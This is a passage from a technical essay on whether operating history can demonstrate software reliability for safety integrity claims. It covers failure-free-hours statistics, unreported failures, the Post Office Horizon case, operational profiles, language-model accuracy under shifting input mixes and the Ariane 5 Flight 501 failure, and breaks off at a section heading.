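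Ladkin's next objection, which is harder to answer, concerns operating systems that carry information forward from moment to moment. One way to restore independence is to treat everything between start-up and shutdown as a single trial, whose input is the complete sequence of everything the system received, with its timing. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so nobody can show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-7 nevertheless calls the statistical approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems. Even restarting may not erase all the earlier information. Ladkin repeats a story that the Linux kernel left part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, and that the random-number generator stopped working properly after somebody tidied this up by setting the memory to zero.

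In Schäbe and Braband's model, the program can have any amount of memory, and its output may depend on every input it has ever received. Grigelionis's limit theorem still applies, so the combined failures from many rare, independent faults approach a Poisson process whose rate is the sum of the separate rates. However, the system has to restart after each failure.

They quote with approval Littlewood's 1975 remark that a result like this gives engineers "carte blanche" to assume a Poisson distribution. Forty years later, he and Ladkin wrote that the conditions for the mathematics "must rigorously pertain".

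The theorem seems weakest for the mature software that people most want to reuse. Schäbe and Braband compare it to the central limit theorem, which needs many small influences, none of them dominant. A mature program may have only one or two faults left that matter. Failures from such a fault will still look much like a Poisson process if a rare and random input triggers it, but not if the trigger is a counter that overflows after two years of continuous running.

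In practice the two sides can agree on a large class of software. Ladkin accepts that a function is effectively memoryless if it returns to the same starting state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do. The developer has to prove that the function always resets this way, or identify every exception and leave it out of the statistics. Ladkin also accepts cyclic functions, which reset at fixed points, if the developer treats all the inputs in a cycle as a single input.

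Some functions that use memory can qualify too. Ladkin's example is a program that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to remember earlier readings, but he divides it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that responds when the rise passes a threshold. The second part needs no memory, so the statistics apply to it. A sensor that measures, reports and resets could therefore meet the condition, but the sensor in his story could not because its error log carried over from one burst of errors to the next.

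Salako and Zhao work out how a small doubt about whether demands are independent affects confidence in a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Their imaginary assessors allow a 5% chance that failures and successes come in clusters, and another 5% that they tend to alternate. As failure-free demands accumulate, the assessors' confidence at first rises almost as it would without these doubts, but then peaks and falls towards zero.

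The clusters cause the fall. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is good, but it could also mean that the test demands were all easy, or that whatever checked the answers missed the wrong ones. In the extreme case, where every outcome repeats the first, software that fails on one demand in 1,000 would have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length. If the demands were independent, its chance of passing 10,000 of them would be about 1 in 22,000.

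Salako and Zhao's method deliberately assumes the worst beliefs consistent with what the assessor has said, so it doesn't show that real confidence should collapse after a long failure-free record. But it gives the assessor a reason to check whether the demands were varied enough before accepting another 10,000 of them as evidence.

### The limit on very high reliability

Even if every assumption holds, the strictest claims take too long to test. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. SIL 3 and SIL 4 both fall in this range.

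Aircraft have stricter requirements still. Littlewood gives one failure in a billion flight hours for critical flight controls, and says that people have mentioned one in a trillion hours for some railway applications. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of operation for a single unit. By the 3/*L* rule, supporting the aircraft figure at 95% confidence requires 342,000 unit-years of failure-free operation, and the railway figure requires 342 million.

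Butler and Finelli's main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. One failure would be a poor basis for a decision, so they also calculate a test that would reject a good system only 5% of the time and accept one ten times worse only 1% of the time. That test has to run until the third failure, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

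Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. At a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. A flight control system needs at least ten inputs a second, and testers cannot reduce that rate. Slower systems also tend to take longer to process each input, and somebody has to check every answer. A reactor protection system is a better candidate for testing because it rarely acts. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran such a test on the software for Sizewell B.

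Developers also can't get around the limit by writing two versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates, because that works only if the versions fail independently. Littlewood cites experiments in which they didn't, partly because different designers tend to make similar mistakes. According to Butler and Finelli, it would take more than 1,000 years of testing to discover that two versions fail together once in 10 million hours.

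*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore wants them to do so where they can, because it helps to show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since it isn't always possible, he expects that standards won't require it, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His view is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which is about ultrareliable systems and leaves room for claims at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

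Littlewood also distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from what they can demonstrate in advance. Some systems have proved extremely reliable over long service, but testing could not have shown this before they went into use.

Long service has its own limit as a guide to the future. Littlewood describes a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993: after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another *t*₀. A short calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that, before seeing the record, the assessor considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, the chance of a further *t* hours without a failure is

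$$\int_0^\infty t_0\, e^{-Lt_0}\, e^{-Lt}\, dL = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

and this is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. Assessors who have good evidence about how the software was developed can begin with a more favourable view, as Bayesian methods allow, and will get better odds. Without such evidence, the sensor's half a million clean hours give it an even chance of another half a million across all the units in use. For a 95% chance, the supplier would need a clean record of 9.5 million hours.

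## Recording hours of use and failures

To divide 3 by the failure-free hours, a supplier needs the total hours and the number of failures from the software's operating history. Suppliers can easily count too many hours and too few failures, and both mistakes make the software look more reliable than it is.

### Counting the hours

A supplier knows how many units it has sold but may not know how many are running. Analog Devices warns that some shipped units sit in storage as spares and that calendar time differs from operating time. Suppose a supplier sold 1,000 sensors in the past year and has heard of no failures. Counting a full year, or 8,760 hours, for each sensor gives 8.76 million hours, which would support a failure rate of 0.34 per million hours at 95% confidence, well within the SIL 2 limit of 1 per million.

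Now suppose that a fifth of the sensors are spares, the plants run 70% of the time, and sales were spread evenly over the year, so the average sensor has been in place for only six months. The true total is then 2.45 million hours. The bound rises to 1.2 per million hours, and the sensor no longer qualifies for SIL 2.

Even operating hours are the wrong measure for software that acts only on demand, because it may run all year and act once. At one demand per year of running, 2.45 million hours contain only 280 demands, which support a claim of about one failure in 93 demands. That meets SIL 1 but just misses SIL 2. A claim like the one Loebl reviewed, of four or five decades without a failure, is even harder to use on its own, because it doesn't include how many copies ran or how often they had to act.

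Hours from different units can be added together only if the failure rate is constant and the same in every unit. For example, a fault that appears after 2,000 hours without a restart would never show up in a thousand units that each run for 1,000 hours. It would show up about 500 times in a single unit that runs for the same total of a million hours and is restarted only after each failure.

In other respects the thousand units are better evidence, because they might receive inputs from hundreds of customers, while the single unit would receive only one customer's inputs for 114 years. Analog Devices suggests telling the assessor if customers have designed a product into ten different applications, since ten teams have then validated it with a wider range of inputs. But extra units add little if they all receive the same inputs. Three identical sensors on one vessel read almost the same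 temperatures, so a fault that stays dormant in one will probably stay dormant in the others.

### How failures go missing

Ladkin requires that every failure be detected, but failures are most easily missed when someone restarts the machine. Replacing a broken part leaves paperwork, whereas a software failure can disappear within seconds and be hard to reproduce. Analog Devices observes that people are used to tolerating software glitches. Failures with minor consequences also tend to go unreported, even though the same failure could be dangerous in another plant.

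Backup equipment also hides failures. Suppose three sensors of different makes measure the same temperature, and the controller uses the middle reading. If one sensor fails and produces a wild value, the controller ignores it, the plant keeps running, and the operator has no incident to report. (Hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine hid software faults in a similar way.) A supplier who wants to use this plant's history has to log every disagreement between the sensors.

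The log can fail too. In Ladkin's story, the sensor crashed because its error log overflowed, so the software that should have recorded the failure had itself failed. A crash like this may leave only a gap in the log. A supplier who searches for entries marked as failures will miss it, and might even count the gap as failure-free running time. The controller that receives the sensor's readings is a better source of evidence, because it can record when they stop.

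### Correcting for unreported failures

Suppose that users report each failure with probability *r*, independently of the others. Software that fails *L* times an hour then produces *rL* reports an hour. Applying the earlier rule to reports instead of failures, *T* hours without a report give a 95% bound of

$$L \approx \frac{3}{rT}$$

If users report only a fifth of failures, 3 million hours without a reported failure support a bound of 5 failures per million hours, not 1. This moves the software from the edge of SIL 2 to the middle of the SIL 1 band, and the supplier would need 15 million hours without a reported failure to support the original bound. For the sensors with 2.45 million true hours, the bound becomes 6.1 per million, about 18 times the figure the supplier first calculated from its sales.

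The supplier also has to estimate *r*, for example by auditing a sample of sites. Suppose engineers check the maintenance logs of several plants that ran the previous version and find 50 failures, 10 of which the plants had reported to the supplier. That suggests *r* = 0.2, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.34. If *r* is 0.10, the bound on the failure rate from 3 million hours of use doubles to 10 per million hours. The audit also misses failures that the plants didn't log, so the true value of *r* is probably lower than the estimate.

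Users also don't report all kinds of failure equally often. If they report every crash but never notice a plausible wrong reading, *r* is 1 for crashes and 0 for wrong readings, and no number of recorded hours can put an upper limit on how often wrong readings occur. Regulators who rely on adverse-event reports about medical devices face the same problem.

Using less history may be better. With complete reporting, 600,000 hours give the same bound as 3 million hours with *r* = 0.2, and nobody has to estimate *r*. A supplier could therefore base its claim on a small group of closely monitored units, provided it chooses them before looking at their failures.

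### The Post Office Horizon system

Some software failures are recorded, but as somebody's mistake. This happened for many years with Horizon, the computer system that Britain's Post Office uses for sales and accounts in its branches. Horizon is not a safety system and has no SIL, but the Post Office relied in court on the system's supposed reliability.

ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, developed Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses that had not occurred. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office used Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing when it prosecuted subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, and other branch workers. The Inquiry found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many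 thousands responsible for losses.

*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling on a claim by subpostmasters, describes how a software failure could become a branch's debt. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. The subpostmaster had to pay in any shortfall under £150, but could pay a larger one at once or ask for time. The branch could not trade in the next period until this was settled. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a witness confirmed that its designers had left it out deliberately. Once the subpostmaster had paid, the cash matched Horizon's figures again, and the accounts no longer showed that anything was wrong.

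Subpostmasters could dispute a figure only by telephoning a helpline, which was not part of Horizon. Some problems reached Fujitsu's support staff, and Fraser considered their internal files a very good means of getting at the truth. In February 2006 one employee wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". In some cases, visiting engineers or the Post Office's auditors had seen what happened and ruled out user error, but Fujitsu blamed the user anyway. Staff also closed incidents with inaccurate codes. When a senior Fujitsu employee produced a summary of these codes for the trial, Fraser rejected it as "wholly unreliable".

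As a result, nobody could say how often Horizon had failed. Fujitsu had no central count of the bugs that subpostmasters' complaints had uncovered. Fraser thought both sides' experts would probably have started from one if it had existed. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists 29 problems, a few of which didn't affect branch accounts. One lasted from 2000 to 2010, and a group of others lasted from 2010 to 2018. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts.

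The Post Office's defence was essentially an argument from operating history. Its barrister suggested that lightning was more likely to strike a subpostmaster than a bug was to cause a loss in the branch's accounts. Fraser disagreed, and thought the expert's overview of Horizon amounted to little more than a claim that it had worked well most of the time.

Even if that claim were true, it would not have shown the likely cause of a shortfall that had already appeared, which was what mattered to an accused subpostmaster. Suppose that bugs cause a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000, and that theft causes a real one in another set in 10,000. Bugs then leave 99.99% of accounts untouched but cause half of all shortfalls. Fraser found a material risk throughout 2000 to 2017 that Horizon was the cause of a shortfall, though he made no findings about individual branches.

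Manual corrections hid some of the errors. When a branch's figures disagreed with those of a bank or another client, Post Office staff sent the branch a correction. They had sent more than 100,000 a year since 2006. The Post Office's expert treated these corrections as a safeguard that made Horizon robust. Fraser did not count them towards its robustness because people made them outside the system. He was right, since a correction shows that something has gone wrong, though not always in the software. The Post Office also issued some corrections wrongly, including 23% of those involving the bank Santander that subpostmasters disputed.

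Lottery sales show how hard it can be to tell user errors from system faults. The lottery terminals had no automatic link to Horizon, and an internal Post Office document described the resulting problems as "non compliance" by branches. Fraser attributed them to a deficiency in Horizon. Corrections to lottery figures fell from £22.8 million in 2007 to under £1 million in 2012, the year he says the Post Office introduced an automatic link. This supports his view, but the link can't explain the whole fall, because the total had already dropped to £4.5 million by 2011.

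Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. Fujitsu had no logs of its most powerful users' access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when these users logged on and off.

No one can calculate *r* from records like these. The number of people known to be affected gives only a rough idea of how much was missing. About 555 people joined the litigation that began in 2016, while the Inquiry counted about 10,000 eligible claimants for redress in 2025, about 18 times as many. This ratio is not a reporting rate, because many people who never sued may still have complained. But anyone who judged the scale of the problem from the court case would have badly underestimated it. *Government, Post Office misunderstood scale of Post Office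 Horizon scandal* (Asian Trader, 2026) reports that the responsible government department admits that it and the Post Office initially underestimated how many subpostmasters would seek compensation.

The experts at the trial agreed that the version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was far more robust than earlier versions. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began with the same assumption, but now says that evidence from Fujitsu and from people who use this version may have weakened that assumption. It plans to explain why in a later volume.

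### What an assessor should ask to see

Fujitsu's original incident files were much better evidence than the summary of their closure codes, so an assessor should ask for original records wherever they exist. The Post Office itself depended on Fujitsu to diagnose shortfalls, and had to request the only data showing which keys somebody had pressed in a branch. An assessor in the same position needs direct access to:

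- each unit's serial number, software version, installation and removal dates, and running hours, preferably from a counter in the unit;
- the number of demands, if the function acts only on demand;
- every unexplained restart, gap in the log and disagreement between channels, which the supplier should count as failures unless it can show otherwise;
- the original complaints and incident reports, including those that staff closed as user error, so that somebody independent can reinvestigate a sample;
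- the evidence for the fraction of failures that users report, with separate figures for failures that are easy and hard to notice;
- a list of everyone who can alter these records, and a log of what they changed.

Some of this information can't be reconstructed years later, so the supplier has to start collecting it before it knows whether it will want to make a claim.

The software engineer Martyn Thomas wanted to make such checks compulsory. In a 2013 reply to Ladkin on the system safety mailing list, he proposed that independent auditors certify a company's methods of recording failures and software changes before anyone uses its software in a safety-related system, and audit them again every year. The company would also have to report every failure, change to the software and unforeseen change in its operating environment to an independent safety assessor. If the assessor decided that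 the case for the system's safety no longer held, the owner would have to make it safe by other means or take it out of service.

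## Comparing past use with intended use

A supplier with complete records knows how often its software has failed, but that record helps predict failures in a new customer's plant only if the past and intended uses match. Somebody has to describe both uses in enough detail to compare them.

### Building an operational profile

The standard way to describe a use is an operational profile, which lists the inputs the software will receive and how often. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to build one at AT&T Bell Laboratories, mainly so that developers could put the most effort into the functions people use most. The developer starts with the types of customer, then works down through the types of user, the modes in which the system runs, the functions people use in each mode, and finally the classes of input to each function.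 At every step the developer estimates each item's share of use, then multiplies the shares along a path to get the frequency of one input class.

Suppose chemical plants send 70% of all the requests a supplier's temperature sensors receive, and 95% of those come from the plants' control systems and the rest from technicians. Of the control systems' requests, 0.2% arrive while something is going wrong in the plant. Nine in ten of these are for the temperature, and half of those return a reading above 400°C. The class "very hot reading during an upset in a chemical plant" then makes up 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.5 of all requests, or about 6 in 10,000.

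The classes can be quite narrow. Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a system that forwards telephone calls. The profile has a separate entry, with a probability of 0.18, for answered voice calls to subscribers without pagers.

For past use, a supplier can take these shares from logs, if it kept them. For the intended use they are a forecast.

A list of frequencies also leaves out the order of events. Usage models, described in a book from the National Academies Press, include that order. The developer identifies the states a system can be in as people use it, the possible moves between them, and the probability of each move. The result is a Markov chain like the one Ladkin proposed for his sensor, but it describes how people use the software instead of what happens inside it.

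### When a rare input becomes common

Some faults rarely cause failures until a new use makes their triggers common. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in that study were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

The earlier formula for the probability of failure on demand also works for classes of input. If class *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the new use, and the software fails on a demand of that class with probability *qᵢ*, then

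$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Nobody knows the *qᵢ*, but a failure-free record limits them. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out the limit for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to many kinds of plant incident. If the record contains *nᵢ* demands of each class, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is roughly

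$$e^{-(n_1 q_1 + n_2 q_2 + \dots)}$$

At 95% confidence, the assessor rules out any combination of *qᵢ* that makes this chance less than 5%. The sum in the exponent can therefore be at most about 3. In the worst case, the whole of that 3 falls on the class where it does the most harm, which is the one with the largest ratio of future share to past demands:

$$\text{pfd} \le 3 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

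If the old and new mixes are the same, this ratio is 1/*N* for every class, where *N* is the total number of demands, and the bound is the usual 3/*N*.

Suppose the record has 3 million failure-free demands, 0.1% of which belonged to a rare class. If the new use has the same mix, the record supports a claim of at most one failure per million demands. But only 3,000 of the recorded demands were in the rare class, so for that class alone the record supports a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. If the class makes up 10% of the new use, it could by itself cause one failure per 10,000 demands, which makes the overall claim a hundred times weaker.

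Bishop and Povyakalo also express this as a loss of relevant evidence. The new mix has nine common demands for every rare one, so the 3,000 rare demands can be matched with only 27,000 of the common ones, and the other 2.97 million add no support for the claim.

| Rare class's share of new use | Demands that still count | Supportable claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as before) | 3 million | 1 failure in 1,000,000 |
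| 1% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

### The sensor's hot hours

An assessor who did the same calculation for Ladkin's sensor, which failed in a plant where extreme heat was routine, would have rejected the claim. Ladkin says only that the old plants reached those extremes occasionally, for some hours. Suppose this was 0.1% of the time, or 500 of the half a million hours. The bound for hot hours alone is then 3/500, or 6 failures per 1,000 hours. If the new plant is hot for three hours a day, an eighth of the time, the overall bound is 0.75 failures per 1,000 hours, or one failure every eight weeks. This is 75 times what SIL 1 allows.

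In the story, however, the sensor fails about every two weeks, four times the rate that even this bound allows. The bound is too optimistic because the old hot spells, unlike the new ones, always ended in a restart that emptied the sensor's error log. The record therefore had no hours of "extreme heat with errors already in the log", the class that mattered. A table of temperatures and their frequencies would have missed this difference, but a usage model would have shown it, because the move from "hot" to "restart" was almost certain in the old plants and rare in the new one.

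### Conditions that nobody listed

The profile can also miss an input because the people who drew it up didn't know it mattered. Ladkin gives two examples.

Some critical software has a maintenance mode that lets engineers look at its internal data. A particular combination of input values switches this mode on, and the software then produces output for the engineers and usually does not perform its critical function. The developers know the combination, but a customer who wants to reuse the software may not, and the operating history that the developers supply will usually contain no examples of it. If the customer's use matches this history exactly, except that the combination occasionally occurs as ordinary data, the software will fail each time it occurs.

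In terms of the formula, the record has no demands in this class, so the assessor can't rule out that the software fails on every such demand, as it does here. If the combination makes up one demand in 10,000, no number of other demands can support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

In Ladkin's other example, assessors were examining software for a moderately critical application. The developer assured them that the software did not depend on GPS signals. It did not need to know its location, it used no library functions known to rely on GPS, and the developer had explicitly tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

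A long history would not have revealed the dependence on the GPS signal if the signal had always been present. No one would have put "GPS signal lost" in the profile either, because everyone involved believed the signal was irrelevant. The assessors found the dependence by creating a condition that had not occurred in ordinary use.

### Identical or similar

Ladkin concludes from the maintenance-mode example that the past and future distributions of inputs must be identical. He also requires identical operating conditions, and wants very high assurance that no environmental influence went unnoticed in the logs. Schäbe and Braband ask only for similar and typical environments, and accept statistical assumptions that are plausible and hold approximately.

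In their model, the distribution of inputs can change as long as the inputs put the software into a wrong state just as often as before. This is mathematically correct. If a plant sends more requests for readings between 20°C and 30°C, and the software handles all of them properly, the failure rate won't rise. But to rely on this, an assessor would have to know which inputs are harmless, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the operating history. An assessor who doesn't know where the faults are can guarantee the same failure rate only by keeping the whole distribution the same, which is Ladkin's condition.

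Patrick Graydon, then a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden, made a more general version of this point in the 2013 mailing-list discussion of Ladkin's essay. He described proven in use as an argument by analogy, in which software that worked in one situation will also work in a similar one. The argument depends on what "similar" means. If the assessor can list the conditions under which the software works, the supplier can simply show that the new plant meets them. Without that list, "similar" has no clear meaning, and Graydon doubted that people can list the conditions for many software systems.

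Bishop and Povyakalo's bound suggests a position between the two sides, because it limits how much each mismatch can weaken the evidence. If a class becomes twice as common, the supplier's record loses at most half its value as evidence, and a supplier with ten times the hours it needs can tolerate a class becoming ten times as common. "Similar" could therefore mean that no class's share has grown by more than the supplier's surplus of evidence allows. Ladkin's maintenance mode would fail this test even though the two mixes are almost the same, because the important class was absent from past use.

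Ladkin's condition of identical use still applies within each class, where it may be easier to defend. The formula assumes that the old and new demands in a class are of the same kind, which was not true of the sensor's hot hours.

### Making a mismatched history usable

The supplier has to choose the classes first, and its interests can conflict with the assessor's. Splitting a class in two can weaken the bound but never strengthen it, because at least one half will have a ratio of future share to past demands as large as the whole class's, or larger. A supplier can therefore get a better figure by drawing the classes broadly. If "all temperatures" were a single class, its share would be 100% in every plant, and any two plants would look identical. The assessor should ask why the supplier chose those classes, and try splitting them further.

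Anyone with the source code can divide up the use less arbitrarily. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) compares how often each segment of the program runs under the old and new profiles. Bishop assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. Under these assumptions, the bound on the failure rate grows by the average increase in how often the segments run, weighted by their length.

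In his smallest example, a program has a common opening segment and two branches, each ten lines long. If each branch runs in half the tests, the bound stays the same even when 99% of later use goes down one branch, because that branch's contribution nearly doubles while the other's falls almost to zero. If testers send 99% of their tests down one branch and customers use both equally, the other branch runs fifty times as often as it did in testing, and the bound becomes 17 times weaker.

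Bishop admits that the second assumption can be challenged. A segment can run as often as before and still fail more often if its inputs are more likely to trigger a fault. The method would probably have drawn attention to the sensor's error-logging code, which ran much more often in the new plant, but it would not have shown that the log was no longer being emptied.

A supplier that finds a mismatch can restrict the new use to conditions the software has already run in. The operators of the new plant could have restarted the sensor after every hot spell, as the old plants did. This would very likely have prevented the crashes, even though nobody yet knew about the log. But restrictions work only if they are enforced, and a customer who bought a sensor to work in extreme heat won't accept a limit on temperature.

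Testing can fill in the classes that the history lacks. In the earlier example, restoring the claim of one failure in a million requires 300,000 failure-free demands in the rare class. The history already has 3,000, so 297,000 tests are needed, about a tenth of the original record. If the customer needs only one failure in 100,000, then 27,000 tests are enough. Running either number of tests is usually quicker than collecting a new history in the new plant, but the tests must reproduce the conditions faithfully, and somebody has to think of the class first. Similarly, Zhao points out that reweighting can correct the proportions in a sample but can't replace observations from regions that the sample excluded.

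The last option is to count the demands of each class while the software is in service, using the table of shares above to set an alarm level. A customer who can tolerate one failure in 100,000 can accept the software until the rare class passes 1% of use, and must then stop relying on the old record or add to it. Zhao proposes something similar for services built on language models, with light monitoring between fuller assessments and a list of changes that require a new one. Monitoring is more important for these services because users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. But this method only counts classes that someone has defined, so it would not have counted losses of the GPS signal.

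### How much an error in the profile matters

Since the future profile is a forecast, it will be wrong to some degree. Errors about rare classes do the most damage. Bishop and Povyakalo imagine 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes, one of which received only six tests. If the real use matches the tests, they support a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the supportable claim falls to one failure in 25, a fortyfold loss. (The simple formula gives 51-fold, because it is too pessimistic for a class with so few tests.)

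Extra tests provide protection for little effort. Another 300 tests of the rare class reduce the possible loss from fortyfold to about 2.3-fold. Some loss remains because a different class is now the weakest. If every class gets 300 extra tests, which increases the original total by half, the claim of one in 1,000 still holds for any error of up to ten percentage points. For smaller errors, the paper suggests a minimum number of tests per class. Requiring at least five tests for each of fifty very rare classes would add at most 250 tests to a programme of 4,600. However, five tests in 4,600 only protect against a class reaching about 0.1% of use, so this minimum would have done little for the sensor.

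There is less evidence from real products. Bishop's plot for a commercial teleswitch shows its reliability dropping suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests that the product may have been moving from field trials to full service, which would fit a change of profile.

*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) looks at how a wrong profile misdirects the testing itself. In its numerical example, a tester who assumes the wrong share for one module divides the tests badly, and the delivered reliability is 0.815% below the best achievable. For software that would otherwise have succeeded on 99.9% of demands, the same relative loss would mean about nine times as many failures.

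How much a change in use affects reliability depends on the software, as recent work on language models shows. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) reports results for four models on tasks from four public test sets, two on programming and two on reading comprehension, with each model's context cleared between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions in one reading set, but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions in the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 90.0% and 84.0%, respectively.

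A customer who expects 90% of questions to be yes/no would calculate a success rate of 87% for GPT-4o. If the true share is 10%, the rate is 59%, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row falls from 26% to 0.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change in mix lowers the success rate only from 89% to 85%. The ranking also depends on the mix, since GPT-4o has the higher success rate if more than 97% of the questions are yes/no. These mixes are hypothetical. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based theirs on the sizes of the test sets, and say that such stand-ins are not suitable for real deployments.

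An error in the profile's shares has little effect if the software is about equally reliable in every class. The language models' test results show whether this is true of them, but a record with no failures can't show it. The assessor then has to allow for the possibility that the software is much less reliable in one rarely used class, which is why the profile matters so much for such a record.

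Learned components also make it harder to define a class. A conventional program can guarantee that two ways of writing the same request get the same answer, for example by ignoring spaces, but a neural network offers no such guarantee. Zhao and colleagues (2021) say in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that profile-based methods for traditional software don't account for this sensitivity to small changes, or for the enormous number of possible inputs when each input is an image.

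When Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, changed the formatting of prompts but not their meaning, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points. A profile for such a model therefore needs a second layer of frequencies, for the ways users phrase and format each request. Sclar's experiment did not measure how often real users write in the formats that cause failures. Zhao suggests judging such a profile by whether it predicts failures in later use, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the complete method.

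## Reusing software in a new system: Ariane 5 and Therac-25

Software's operating record depends on the inputs it receives, which an operational profile describes, and on the system around it. An undemanding flight path or a hardware interlock may have kept a fault from doing harm, and a developer who moves the software to a new system can lose that protection. This happened with the European rocket Ariane 5 and the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine.

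### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) sets out the findings of the independent Inquiry Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

Ariane 5 navigated with an inertial reference system, a unit whose own computer calculated the rocket's orientation and movements from laser gyro and accelerometer readings. It sent the results to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The unit, particularly its software, was practically the same as Ariane 4's.

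Part of that software, the alignment function, finds north and the vertical while the rocket stands on the pad. Its results mean nothing after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it kept running until 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the countdown could resume quickly if somebody halted it in its last seconds. Normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, and repeating it could make the rocket miss a short launch window. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

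The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded that limit. The function would have switched off about ten seconds later.

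The rocket began to break up less than three seconds after the overflow:

1. The failed conversion raised an error in the backup unit, which shut itself down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down for the same reason. The main computer had nothing to switch to.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, and the main computer read it as flight data.
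4. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters came away, and the self-destruct system fired.

### How the fault got through

The developers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause one and protected four. They didn't protect all seven because they wanted the computer to use at most 80% of its capacity. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision.

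That reasoning led to the right conclusion for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept horizontal bias safely below the limit. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, or had fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off. Years of successful flights therefore showed that the conclusion held for Ariane 4, but not that anyone understood why it held.

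The shutdown also had a rationale. The specification required the unit to stop its processor after any exception because the Ariane programme was mainly concerned with random hardware failures, which a healthy backup can handle. Robert Eachus, who took part in online discussions of the accident in 1997, wrote that the developers had proved that such an error would mean faulty hardware. He considered the proof correct for Ariane 4. On Ariane 5 the error came from a systematic failure, so the backup had the same problem.

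The unit's tests went beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Board says a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure.

The other chance was the simulation of complete flights. The project planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. It gave four reasons: the units were already considered fully qualified, the test signals would not be precise enough, real equipment could not simulate failures, and the simulator ran on a slower cycle than the units. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a "definite risk" in assuming that the units' qualification, or their previous use on Ariane 4, had validated them for the new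 rocket.

### What the Ariane 4 record was worth

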